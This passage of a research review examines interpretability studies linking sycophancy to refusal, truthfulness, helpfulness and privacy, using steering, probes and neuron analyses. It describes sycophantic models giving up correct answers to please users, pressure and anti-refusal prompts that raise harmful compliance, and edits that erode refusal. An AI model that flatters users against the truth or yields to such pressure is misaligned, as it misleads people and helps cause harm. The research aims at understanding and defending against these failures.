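Large changes in sycophancy had little consistent effect on direct refusal. This negative result is stronger because the search for the feature favored finding such an effect. One-seventh of the pairs involved harmful requests, where the sycophantic answer was supposed to comply and the independent one was supposed to withhold help, so the chosen feature could partly represent compliance with harm. The 400 prompts for measuring sycophancy also included 57 harmful requests.

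In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to be warmer, which tends to increase sycophancy. When users stated a false belief, the warm models made errors 11 percentage points more often than the originals. The warm models still refused harmful requests from AdvBench about as often as the originals did. This agrees with the Qwen result, but AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful and may not reveal a small loss of refusal.

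Researchers disagree about whether warmth itself causes the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on a cold, neutral version of the same conversations and found no comparable loss of accuracy. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the damage from training on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to the change in data rather than to warmth. Sycophancy rose while direct refusal held steady, and this matters more than the cause for understanding how the two are linked.

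Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found mixed results when they trained four models on warm rewrites of ShareGPT answers. Compliance with 300 harmful instructions rose from 38 to 52 percent in SmolLM3-3B and from 40 to 49 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. It fell from 61 to 36 percent in Mistral-7B and from 96 to 56 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. Their test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliance, so a change in wording could account for some of these shifts.

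They also rewrote the user's messages to sound blunt and skeptical, leaving the assistant's answers unchanged. After training on these conversations, compliance was between 18 and 36 percent, lower than before training in all four models. This is compatible with the idea that models learn to accommodate agreeable users. But the experiment measured refusal and warmth, not sycophancy, so it can't show that sycophancy changed.

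### Refusal when the user applies pressure

A plain request for something harmful gives a model little reason to be sycophantic, so Wang and colleagues repeated the 296 requests with one of four endings attached. The endings appeal to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment, for example by calling a refusal a betrayal. Each one also urges the model to answer directly.

For this pressure test, they used stronger injections than for the direct test: 10 instead of 5 in the 2B model, 80 instead of 40 in the 9B and 30 instead of 5 in the 35B-A3B. They then ran both tests on the models with these stronger injections. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

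| Model | Version | Direct refusal | Pressure refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Base | 41.9 | 65.2 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| | With injection | 75.7 | 75.0 |
| 9B | Base | 87.2 | 90.9 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.4 | 65.5 |
| | With injection | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| 35B-A3B | Base | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.4 | 64.2 |
| | With injection | 85.8 | 90.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers lowered pressure refusal by 7.8 points in the 2B model, 25.3 in the 9B and 27.7 in the 35B-A3B. Training with the injection restored 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points, respectively, which is about 95 percent of the loss in the 35B-A3B.

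The base models refused more often when the user applied pressure, perhaps because a plea not to refuse suggests that the request is one to refuse. In the two larger models, fine-tuning on sycophantic answers reversed this, so that pressure lowered refusal by 13 to 16 points. Injection restored the original pattern. Direct refusal changed much less, falling by 1.7 points in the 9B and rising by 5.4 in the 35B-A3B. In these two models, the benefit was concentrated on requests with pressure.

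In the 2B model, by contrast, direct refusal rose by 33.8 points, almost twice as much as pressure refusal, so the injection seems to have made the model more inclined to refuse in general. Injecting the same feature at half the strength lowered direct refusal by 7.1 points. Testing the model on harmless requests would help show whether the stronger injection made it safer or merely more reluctant to answer.

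A paired comparison shows that the recovery is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues took the requests that both trained versions of a model refused without pressure, then counted harmful answers to the same requests with pressure added. The 35B-A3B model had 235 such requests. The ordinary fine-tuned version alone gave harmful help on 54 of them, and the injected version alone did so on none. The corresponding counts were 29 and 2 for the 9B model, and 16 and 1 for the 2B.

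The cause of the recovery is harder to establish. Wang and colleagues report random-direction controls for sycophancy and direct refusal, but not for pressure refusal, where the effect is largest. Their best evidence that the chosen feature matters comes from strengths of 5 or less, but the pressure results come from strengths of 10 to 80, where a random direction might also have restored refusal.

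The selection of checkpoints (saved versions of the trained models) is another weakness. The original checkpoints came from a procedure based on sycophancy and answer quality, but Wang and colleagues describe the revised positive settings as exploratory. If they tried several settings and reported a favorable one, the recovery may be smaller in a new training run. They also used only one random seed. Given the paired counts, I expect some of the effect to persist in the larger models, but not necessarily all of it.

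The feature search included harmful requests, which weakens this result, though it strengthened the negative one. If the feature partly represents compliance with harmful requests, injecting it could limit how much compliance the model learns without involving sycophancy. Repeating the search without the 200 harmful pairs would test this.

The experiment does not include a model trained only on the 1,000 ordinary instruction examples. Earlier studies have found that benign fine-tuning can weaken refusal, so some of the drop in refusal attributed to the sycophantic data may come from fine-tuning in general.

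### Separate features in Llama 3.1 8B

The injection experiment changes one feature and measures both behaviors. A small, informal experiment from 2026 tested whether refusal and sycophancy use the same features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used LlamaScope, a set of SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer, on layers 7 to 25.

For refusal, the prompts were harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless ones from Alpaca. For sycophancy, they were multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly with high confidence, each shown with and without a sentence claiming that three other AIs had agreed on a wrong answer. At each layer, the search kept features that pointed in roughly the same direction as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. It then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each feature affected the output.

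Refusal features had their strongest effect at layer 11 and sycophancy features at layer 18. The two lists had no features in common at any reported layer, whether the search allowed 5, 10 or 20 features per behavior.

This sounds like strong evidence for separate mechanisms, but two random lists would almost always give the same result. With ten picks each from 32,768 features, the expected number of shared features is

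10 × 10 / 32,768 ≈ 0.003

so there would be no overlap about 99.7 percent of the time. The actual lists were often shorter than ten, because few features had a large enough effect. At layer 9, for instance, there were eight refusal features and four sycophancy features. In the reported layers from 15 upward, no refusal features qualified at all, so there was nothing for the sycophancy features to overlap with.

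The search first narrowed the 32,768 features by direction, so it selected from a smaller pool. If ten features for each behavior were drawn at random from the same pool of 100, the two sets would share one feature on average, but about a third of the time they would share none. Finding no overlap is therefore weak evidence against modest sharing.

The lack of overlap between the refusal and sycophancy lists is better evidence against heavy sharing than against any sharing at all. The search recovered four refusal features already known from earlier work, so it can find the same features more than once, at least for refusal. If refusal and sycophancy depended mainly on the same few features, some should have appeared on both lists. Repeating the sycophancy search with new questions would show whether that list is equally stable.

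The studies also measure different behaviors as sycophancy. Giving in to three other AIs is conformity to peers, since no user has expressed a preference, while Wang and colleagues measured flattery and validation of the user. These behaviors may not share a mechanism, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions even for sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. The top feature in the Llama experiment also responded to logic and math notation, so it was not specific to social pressure.

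The experiment also did not test effects across layers. LlamaScope has a separate SAE for each layer, so a signal that persists from layer 11 to layer 18 can appear as two unrelated features. A refusal feature at layer 11 could also influence the sycophancy features at layer 18. Suppressing the sycophancy features and then measuring refusal would be more informative than comparing lists of features.

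### How separate features could meet

Refusal and sycophancy could have separate features and still affect each other when a request carries social pressure. Suppose a model refuses whenever

h − s × p > 0

where h is how harmful the request seems, p is the amount of pressure and s is how much the model gives in to pressure. One set of features could supply h and another s × p, with no feature in common. They would meet only in a later layer that depends on their difference.

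Suppose h is 3 and sycophantic training has raised s to 4. On a plain request, p is 0, so the total is 3 and the model refuses. Under pressure, p is 1, so the total falls to −1 and the model complies. If injection limits s to 1, the total under pressure is 2 and the model refuses. The total for the plain request is 3 with or without injection, so a test of direct refusal would show no difference.

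This fits the main pattern in the 9B and 35B-A3B models. It doesn't fit the 2B model, where injection also changed direct refusal, and it doesn't explain why the base models refused more under pressure. The endings may have caused that by changing h, if pleading makes a request look more suspicious.

Steering experiments partly support a link between sycophancy and refusal. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steering toward sycophancy generally raised the attack success rate, and the sycophancy vectors pointed partly against the refusal direction. Across all traits studied, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain harmful prompts. When the prompt also included a simple attack, such as an instruction not to apologize or refuse, steering for some traits raised the rate by more than 30 points.

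But the same thing happens with traits that have no obvious connection to pleasing anyone. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Qwen2.5-7B toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. On average, this raised the attack success rate by 0.6 points on plain requests and 24.1 points when the prompt forbade the usual refusal wording. A prompt that brings a model close to complying may make the effect of almost any edit easier to see.

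The endings in the Qwen experiment combine an emotional appeal with an instruction to answer, so injection could have restored refusal by countering either one. Researchers could test the two separately by adding only the appeal to one group of requests and only the instruction to another. If injection restored refusal mainly against the appeal, and injecting random directions did not, that would be good evidence that sycophancy was responsible. If it worked equally well against the instruction alone, it more likely made the models less obedient in general.

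## Sycophancy and honesty

When a model gives up a correct answer because a user objects, it may no longer represent that answer as correct, or it may still do so and defer anyway. In the first case, an edit against sycophancy would have to change the components that make answers correct, so it could easily interfere with a truthfulness edit. In the second, a developer could make the model more resistant to pressure without changing its knowledge. Two 2026 studies looked for attention heads common to sycophancy and truth and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

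### Heads that track giving in

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B questions from TruthfulQA, then objected to the answers. They trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether it was abandoning a correct answer or keeping it. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6 percent accurate at layer 15. Probes on attention heads were accurate for only a small set of heads, mainly in the middle layers.

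The probe on Gemma's residual stream was the most accurate, but steering the residual stream along that probe's direction left the rate of abandoned answers about the same. Steering the selected heads lowered the rate. The table gives the percentages, including a control that added random directions to the heads.

| Model | Edit to the heads | First answer correct | Correct after objection | Right answers given up |
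|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| | Random | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| | Sycophancy | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| | Random | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| | Sycophancy | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |

The edit barely changed the accuracy of either model's first answers. The evidence that it reduced sycophancy is much stronger for Llama than for Gemma. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. If the test set was that size, Llama gave up 44 of 85 correct answers before the edit and 21 of 84 after it. Gemma gave up 35 of 86 before and 31 of 90 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

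With the edit, Gemma gave 18 more correct answers after an objection, but ten of them came from correcting wrong first answers. Llama's whole gain came from keeping right answers. The edit also made both models abandon their answers less often on two other question sets, MMLU and ARC, by 0.9 to 7.6 percentage points.

### How limited the overlap is

Genadi and colleagues then compared their sycophancy directions in Gemma with the truthful directions from inference-time intervention. They report "limited overlap". The cosine between the two probes on the same head averaged −0.22, with a spread of 0.12, and 32 percent of the top 32 heads were the same.

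The paper gives no chance baseline for the overlap in heads. Gemma-3-4B has 272 attention heads, so two random sets of 32 would share about 3.8 on average, while the two searches shared about ten. Random sets drawn only from the middle half of the network would share about 7.5. The overlap is therefore higher than "limited" suggests, though some of it probably comes from both searches favoring the same layers.

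The cosine between the sycophancy probe and the truth probe is negative, so a developer's edits toward truth and away from sycophancy would mildly reinforce each other.

The behavioral test is better evidence of separation. Genadi and colleagues found that steering Gemma along the truthful direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not change how often it abandoned its answers. Steering along the sycophancy direction made it abandon answers less often, with little effect on the accuracy of its first answers. That reduction was small, so repeating the comparison in Llama would strengthen the evidence.

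### Shared heads in twelve models

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found far more sharing. The study ranked every attention head for two tasks. In the sycophancy task, a user states an answer and asks, "Am I correct?" In the factual task, the model judges whether a statement is true or false. For each task, a head's importance is

w = ‖W(v̄_wrong − v̄_right)‖

where v̄ is the average vector that the head carries to the last token on prompts with wrong or right claims, and W is the head's output matrix. A head scores highly if its contribution to the residual stream depends strongly on whether the claim is wrong.

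Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the two tasks shared 40 to 87 percent of their top heads, with a median of 67 percent. In Gemma-2-2B, they shared 13 of 15, compared with about one expected by chance. A permutation test that kept the number of heads in each layer fixed also ruled out chance in all eight models where Pandey ran it. Some of the overlap comes from heads that are active in many tasks, since a control task that involved no judgment of correctness still shared five of the 15.

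The number of shared heads depends on the ranking method. When Pandey ranked heads by activation patching instead, the tasks shared 10 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and 11 of 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 of 15 in Llama-3.1-8B.

Setting the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero raised its agreement with false claims from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy on true-or-false statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent. The heads therefore help this model resist a user's false claims, but it can judge isolated statements without them, even though they rank among the most important heads for that task.

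Not all other models follow this pattern. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B lowered sycophancy by 61 points. Its factual accuracy stayed at 50 percent, the level expected from guessing, so it had no accuracy above chance to lose. In the two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had no clear effect on sycophancy, but removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised agreement with false claims by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1 and 27 in Llama-3.3.

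### Noticing an error and giving in to it

Pandey attributes the disagreement with Genadi and colleagues to differences in prompt format, but the two studies also searched for different things. In both of Pandey's tasks, the prompts differ in whether a claim is true, so the ranking finds heads that respond to a false claim, whatever the model then replies. Genadi and colleagues used conversations in which the user objected to the model's correct answer, and compared those where the model gave in with those where it did not.

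Both results can therefore be right. A model may use many of the same heads to detect an error in a user's message and in an isolated statement, then use other heads to determine whether to defer. Neither study fully tests this explanation, because Pandey used only single-turn prompts and Genadi and colleagues used only conversations with an objection.

A third result fits the account. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B to separate true from false statements, then applied them to cases where the model changed its answer to match a user who claimed expertise. The probes had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. Editing the model along the direction such a probe finds would probably miss many sycophantic lies, just as steering along the truthful direction left Gemma's abandoned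 answers unchanged.

Chat training seems to make truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. In the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, the probes reached 0.74 on these lies, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. A probe trained on all kinds of truth and lying together still worked well on each kind, so the chat model retains a direction common to them, but training on factual statements alone doesn't find it.

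The same paper also gives a reason to distrust ordinary cosines between probes. Across pairs of datasets, the cosine explained 56 percent of the variation in how well one dataset's probe worked on another. A modified version explained 98 percent:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so directions along which the activations barely vary contribute little to the modified cosine. Genadi and colleagues' −0.22 is an ordinary cosine, and the modified cosine could be quite different.

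### Agreement with false claims, agreement with true ones, and praise

So far, sycophancy has meant endorsing a false answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues tested whether changing that behavior also changes sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, where the user is right. They built nine datasets of arithmetic problems and simple facts, varying whether the user's claim was correct and whether praise was present. For each behavior, they computed a direction as a difference between means and steered three models along it.

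The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points. The last column shows the larger of the changes in the two behaviors the edit did not target.

| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
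| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

The side effects are small next to the intended effects, although the 7.9-point side effect for praise in Llama is larger than some of the intended effects elsewhere. The choice of layer also matters, because only 11 to 63 percent of layers, depending on the model and behavior, allowed an edit that changed its target by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as anything else.

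These models almost never agreed with false claims before steering, so the experiment increased sycophantic agreement instead of reducing it. A harder test on TruthfulQA questions is closer to what a developer would do. Steering Qwen3-30B away from sycophantic agreement had a selective but weak effect, lowering it from 49.8 to 45.3 percent of replies while genuine agreement went from 6.2 to 6.0 percent.

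Praise is the most clearly separate of the three behaviors. Its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for both kinds of agreement at every layer, and a linear score still detected praise after the agreement directions were removed.

The separation between the two kinds of agreement is harder to interpret, because their directions could be nearly perpendicular and still be made from the same two parts. Suppose a reply adds a vector a to the activations when it agrees with the user and a perpendicular vector t when its answer is true. In a balanced dataset, the direction for sycophantic agreement is then proportional to a − t and the direction for genuine agreement to a + t. Their cosine is

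(|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

If early layers represent agreement but not yet truth, t is close to zero and the cosine is close to 1. Once t is as long as a, the cosine is 0. The measured cosine followed this pattern, falling from about 0.99 to about 0.07.

The same two parts would also make steering selective. Adding a − t pushes the model toward agreement and away from the truth. Both pushes favor agreeing when the user is wrong, but they cancel when the user is right. Subtracting a − t to reduce sycophantic agreement would therefore also push the model toward the truth. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty, but their vectors could be used to test this. If steering along the sycophancy direction changes a model's accuracy on questions where the user states no view, that direction includes a truth component.

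### Opinions and social motives

Many questions that invite sycophancy have no correct answer. In five models, Pandey found that agreeing with a user's opinion relies on many of the same heads as agreeing with a false claim. But the directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.14 and 0.14. Zeroing the shared heads changed agreement with opinions by no more than 6.5 points in any of the four models tested.

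*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the relation between factual and opinion sycophancy depends on the model. In a Gemma model, the steering vectors for the two had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each vector controlled the other behavior about as well as its own. In a Llama model, the cosine similarity was −0.11, and the opinion vector could move opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 points, while the factual vector moved it by only 19. So the weak effect of pinpoint tuning on opinions in Llama-2-13B may not carry over to Gemma.

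Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive instead of topic. They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, each under several system prompts. Three of the prompts described a person who agrees, either out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A fourth described a balanced, honest person, and a fifth opposed sycophancy. A judge model given only the replies identified which of the five prompts had produced them 57.8 percent of the time. Probes on the activations separated the first four prompts perfectly from layer 14 onward.

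Part of that perfect score may come from the wording of the system prompts. When the pressure came only from the situation, probes still separated the motives with 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 18. However, probes trained on one kind of prompt worked less well on the other.

To test whether these representations affect behavior, Jain and colleagues found the main directions along which each motive shifted the activations away from the neutral prompt. Adding eight of those directions to a neutral run recovered an average of 98 percent of the shift in behavior for approval-seeking, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. The last two figures varied enormously between situations, so only the first is reliable.

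Removing the directions from a sycophantic run had little effect. Even removing 32 directions caused less than 7 percent of the disruption caused by zeroing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents each motive redundantly, so the rest of the network can compensate. The design probably also contributed, because the experiment removed the directions at only one layer and only at the last token, so later attention heads could still attend to the system prompt.

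The heads behind the three motives also overlapped. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other two motives, while none mattered specifically for approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Steering against one motive may therefore be possible where deleting its heads is not. But the study did not steer from one motive to another, so it is unknown whether such an edit would affect the other motives.

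### Persona vectors

Some edits target sycophancy as a broad character trait. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds one vector for sycophancy and another for hallucination, using a method from a 2025 paper on persona vectors by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues. The method uses system prompts to elicit replies with and without the trait, and a judge model checks them. The difference in average activations between the two sets of replies gives a vector for each layer.

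A vector of this kind will probably affect several forms of sycophancy. Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that when a set of examples mixes agreement and praise, the difference in means overlaps with the directions for both. This explains how a single vector can reduce sycophancy in general even if agreement and praise are separable. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, which don't come from examples of sycophancy, can work about as well as one built for the purpose.

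Broader interventions carry a greater risk of side effects on other traits. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.60 between the vectors for nervousness and carelessness, and steering toward nervousness also made the model more careless, though by a smaller amount. Hallucination may be harder to isolate than sycophancy in some models. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering reduced unwanted traits to below 6 percent and kept coherence above 89 percent, except for hallucination in Llama, where coherence fell to 40 percent, making that vector a poor substitute for a truthfulness edit.

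Trait names can also mislead. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025) found that a sycophancy vector correlated notably with one for "honesty-humility", a personality trait that includes sincerity and modesty. The researchers suspect that modesty explains the link. The honesty-humility vector is weak evidence about whether a model asserts what it represents as false.

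### What an edit to one kind leaves unchanged

Stopping a model from abandoning correct answers will probably not remove its flattery. The effect on opinion sycophancy is less predictable. Opinion sycophancy would probably change along with factual sycophancy in the Gemma model with closely aligned vectors, but much less in Llama.

Accuracy without social pressure should also stay about the same if the edit steers a few heads at moderate strength. Training the heads is riskier and led to a 15-point drop in SmolLM3-3B under a changed prompt. Most agreement with users who are right should also remain if the edit avoids the early layers.

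These expectations apply to the first edit made to a model, and that edit may change the effect of the next one. Pandey trained Mistral-7B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which cut its sycophancy from 28 to 2 percent. Removing the sycophancy direction slightly widened the gap between the model's responses to true and false statements before this training, but narrowed it by 18 percent afterward. A steering vector that doesn't harm truthfulness in the original model could therefore harm it after anti-sycophancy training.

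## Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness, and by fairness and privacy

Edits to two behaviors interfere most directly when the behaviors require opposite settings of the same neuron. The most detailed tests of this pair helpfulness with harmlessness, and fairness with privacy. All four are closely tied to refusal, since a model can pass a test of harmlessness, fairness or privacy by refusing a bad request, while a model trained only to be helpful learns to answer it.

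### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for the neurons that safety training changes most. (A different group developed pinpoint tuning.) They trained the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained them on pairs of replies to prefer the less harmful one. Both rounds trained only a multiplier for each neuron's activation. The vector that each neuron writes to the residual stream stayed the same, so the neuron's activations before and after safety training are comparable.

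The researchers had the model write replies to 200 prompts before its safety training. They ran both versions of the model on that text and gave each neuron a change score:

S = √(average over tokens of (a_after − a_before)²)

Here a_before and a_after are the neuron's activations on the same token. If safety training raises a neuron's activation from 1 to 3 on half the tokens and doesn't change it on the rest, the neuron's score is √2, or about 1.4. Real scores were far lower, and only 876 neurons in Llama-2-7B scored above 0.1.

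To test whether the high-scoring neurons cause safe replies, Chen and colleagues patched their activations throughout generation. For each new token, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and recorded the activations of these neurons. They then ran the other model on the same text with those values in place of its own, added the token it produced, and repeated. The effect could therefore build up over a whole reply, whereas activation patching usually tests a single token.

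A separate model scored each reply for safety, with lower scores meaning safer replies. On BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety, safety training lowered Llama-2-7B's score from −2.4 to −11.8. Patching 20,000 neurons, 5.7 percent of the total, lowered it to −12.0. Patching the same number of random neurons in each layer had no effect.

The paper reports that patching restored over 90 percent of the safety performance. On BeaverTails, patching recovered all of the improvement from safety training in Llama-2, 97 percent of it in Mistral and 81 percent in Gemma. On HarmBench and a collection of jailbreak prompts, it recovered between 70 and 82 percent in all three models. The 20,000 neurons therefore account for most of the effect of safety training.

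The number of safety neurons researchers find also depends on the detection method. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, a 2025 conference version of the study, still puts them at about 5 percent of all neurons. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* and found that safety neurons make up less than 1 percent of the model.

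### Swapping the settings of shared neurons

Chen and colleagues repeated the search on models trained to prefer more helpful replies. About 15,000 neurons were on both the harmlessness and the helpfulness lists. The paper doesn't state the length of the helpfulness list, but if it also had 20,000 of Llama-2-7B's 352,256 neurons, the overlap expected by chance would be

20,000 × 20,000 / 352,256 ≈ 1,100

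Clustering in certain layers would raise the overlap expected by chance, but not by enough to explain the result. Even if both lists came from the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they would share only about 4,500 neurons by chance. When the researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, more than 95 percent of the safety neurons were the same each time, which gives a ceiling for the overlap. An overlap of 15,000 is about three-quarters of the way from chance to that ceiling.

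The researchers then copied the activations of the shared neurons from the helpful model into the harmless one, and vice versa. The table shows how each swap changed the receiving model's cost and its helpfulness, as scored by a second model.

| Model | Activations copied | Change in cost (lower is safer) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Helpful into harmless | +9.7 | +9.3 |
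| | Harmless into helpful | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Helpful into harmless | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| | Harmless into helpful | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-7B | Helpful into harmless | +2.8 | +2.1 |
| | Harmless into helpful | −8.3 | −2.9 |

Safety training had lowered the cost by 9.4 in Llama-2, 5.9 in Mistral and 5.4 in Gemma. Copying in the helpful model's settings therefore undid all of that reduction in Llama-2 and Mistral and about half of it in Gemma. Chen and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models less helpful because safety and helpfulness require different activations from the same neurons.

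The swaps show that these neurons can make a model either more helpful or more harmless. But the researchers measured both scores on BeaverTails, where refusing a harmful request is unhelpful almost by definition, so the test itself created some of the conflict between the scores. Running the swap on ordinary requests, where a good reply is both helpful and harmless, would show whether the conflict extends beyond the choice between answering and refusing. Even on BeaverTails, the conflict was uneven. In Mistral, the harmless model's settings made the helpful model much safer and lowered its helpfulness by only 1.1 points.

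### Neurons that respond to any training

A high change score may also mean only that a neuron is very active. If training multiplies a neuron's activation by 1 + δ, and its input stays the same, then

S = |δ| × typical size of the activation

A neuron with a typical activation of 5 and a multiplier of 1.02 scores 0.1. So does a neuron with a typical activation of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1.5, although training changed its multiplier 25 times as much. Neurons that are strongly active in any conversation could therefore rank high after almost any training, so goals that have little to do with each other would share many high-ranking neurons.

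The tokens that the top safety neurons promote are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues listed ten of these neurons in Llama-2-7B and found no safety-related words among their top tokens. One neuron promotes words for food, another promotes conjunctions, and a third promotes closing brackets.

Correlations with other goals are partial evidence that the overlap between helpfulness and safety isn't just due to neurons that respond to any training. The researchers also trained models on preferences about reasoning and about extracting information from text. In Llama-2 and Mistral, the neuron rankings for these goals correlated much less with the safety ranking than the helpfulness rankings did. Neurons that respond to any training should have ranked high for all of these goals.

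The answer is only partial because the reasoning data included material from Stack Exchange, which has many technical questions, and different neurons may be active on technical text than in conversation. A better control would use conversations but train a preference unrelated to help or harm, such as one for shorter sentences. The swap experiment also needs a control that exchanges an equal number of neurons from outside the shared set. The earlier patching tests make it likely that the safety neurons matter for safety, but they don't show that they matter only for safety and helpfulness.

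### Reward models trained on both goals

A reward model is a network that scores replies, and developers use its scores to train chat models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness or both. They started from six small networks in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters.

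Each goal's set contained the 10 percent of a model's neurons with the highest average activation on that goal's data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets had a Jaccard index of about 50 percent. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer had an index of 30 percent, while sets drawn evenly from the whole network would have one of about 5 percent. More than half of the apparent excess over chance therefore came from both sets being concentrated in the same layers. Ranking by activation alone also makes generally active neurons especially likely to appear in both sets.

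When the researchers switched off the shared neurons in models trained on both goals, accuracy fell by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. At a Jaccard index of 50 percent, the shared set is twice as large as either goal-specific set, but that alone would not explain such a large difference.

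These results show that the shared neurons are important, but they don't show that the goals conflict within them. Tanwar and Atanasova also switched off the top neurons in the single-goal models, which often improved accuracy on tasks for the opposite goal. They interpret this as evidence that the neurons had been suppressing that goal, but most of the accuracies just moved closer to chance.

For example, the harmlessness models preferred a refusal for 98.7 percent of the requests that a model should refuse, but preferred an answer for only 5.8 percent of the requests it should answer. After the deletion, the figures were 71 and 33 percent. Both moved toward 50 percent, as they would with a weaker reward signal. The scores also became more concentrated around zero.

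Their patching test is better evidence of conflict. They copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-goal model into the model trained on both goals. They scored a task +1 if both copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random ones. If every copy had some effect, a score of −0.50 means that the two copies changed accuracy in opposite directions about three-quarters of the time. On helpfulness tasks, the shared neurons averaged −0.04, which shows no clear conflict.

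The drop in scores from training on both goals also varied with model size, at least in one family. On harmlessness tasks, the SmolLM2 models trained on both goals scored lower than the harmlessness-only models by 18.6 points at 135 million parameters, 8.3 at 360 million and 0.4 at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, with drops of between 9 and 13 points at every size.

Training on the combined data also made the largest SmolLM2 model better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer than training on harmlessness alone did. With the combined data, it preferred a refusal for 98 percent of the requests it should refuse and an answer for 68 percent of those it should answer. The harmlessness-only version scored 99.8 and 4.4 percent, so it favored refusal almost regardless of the request.

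Two goals can therefore require opposite activations of the same neuron without conflicting, as long as they require them on different prompts. For example, the neuron can be highly active on a harmless request and nearly inactive on a dangerous one. An edit that fixes the neuron's value on every prompt prevents this variation, so edits for the two goals could conflict even where ordinary training on both would not.

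### Deleting the weights that fairness and privacy share

Deleting the components shared by fairness and privacy appears to improve both behaviors. *The Tug of War Within* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines fairness awareness as the proportion of requests involving bias or discrimination that a model handles appropriately, and privacy awareness as the same proportion for requests involving personal information. A separate model judges the replies.

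In the paper that introduced SPIN, fine-tuning a model for privacy lowered its fairness, and adding an equal amount of fairness data to the training set didn't solve the problem. SPIN instead deletes a few of the model's weights and requires no training. The table compares it with fine-tuning every weight on both kinds of data. Each cell gives fairness and then privacy, in percent.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on both | SPIN |
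|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8 / 74.1 | 54.2 / 79.0 | 75.0 / 84.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3 / 66.4 | 55.7 / 77.9 | 63.4 / 71.5 |
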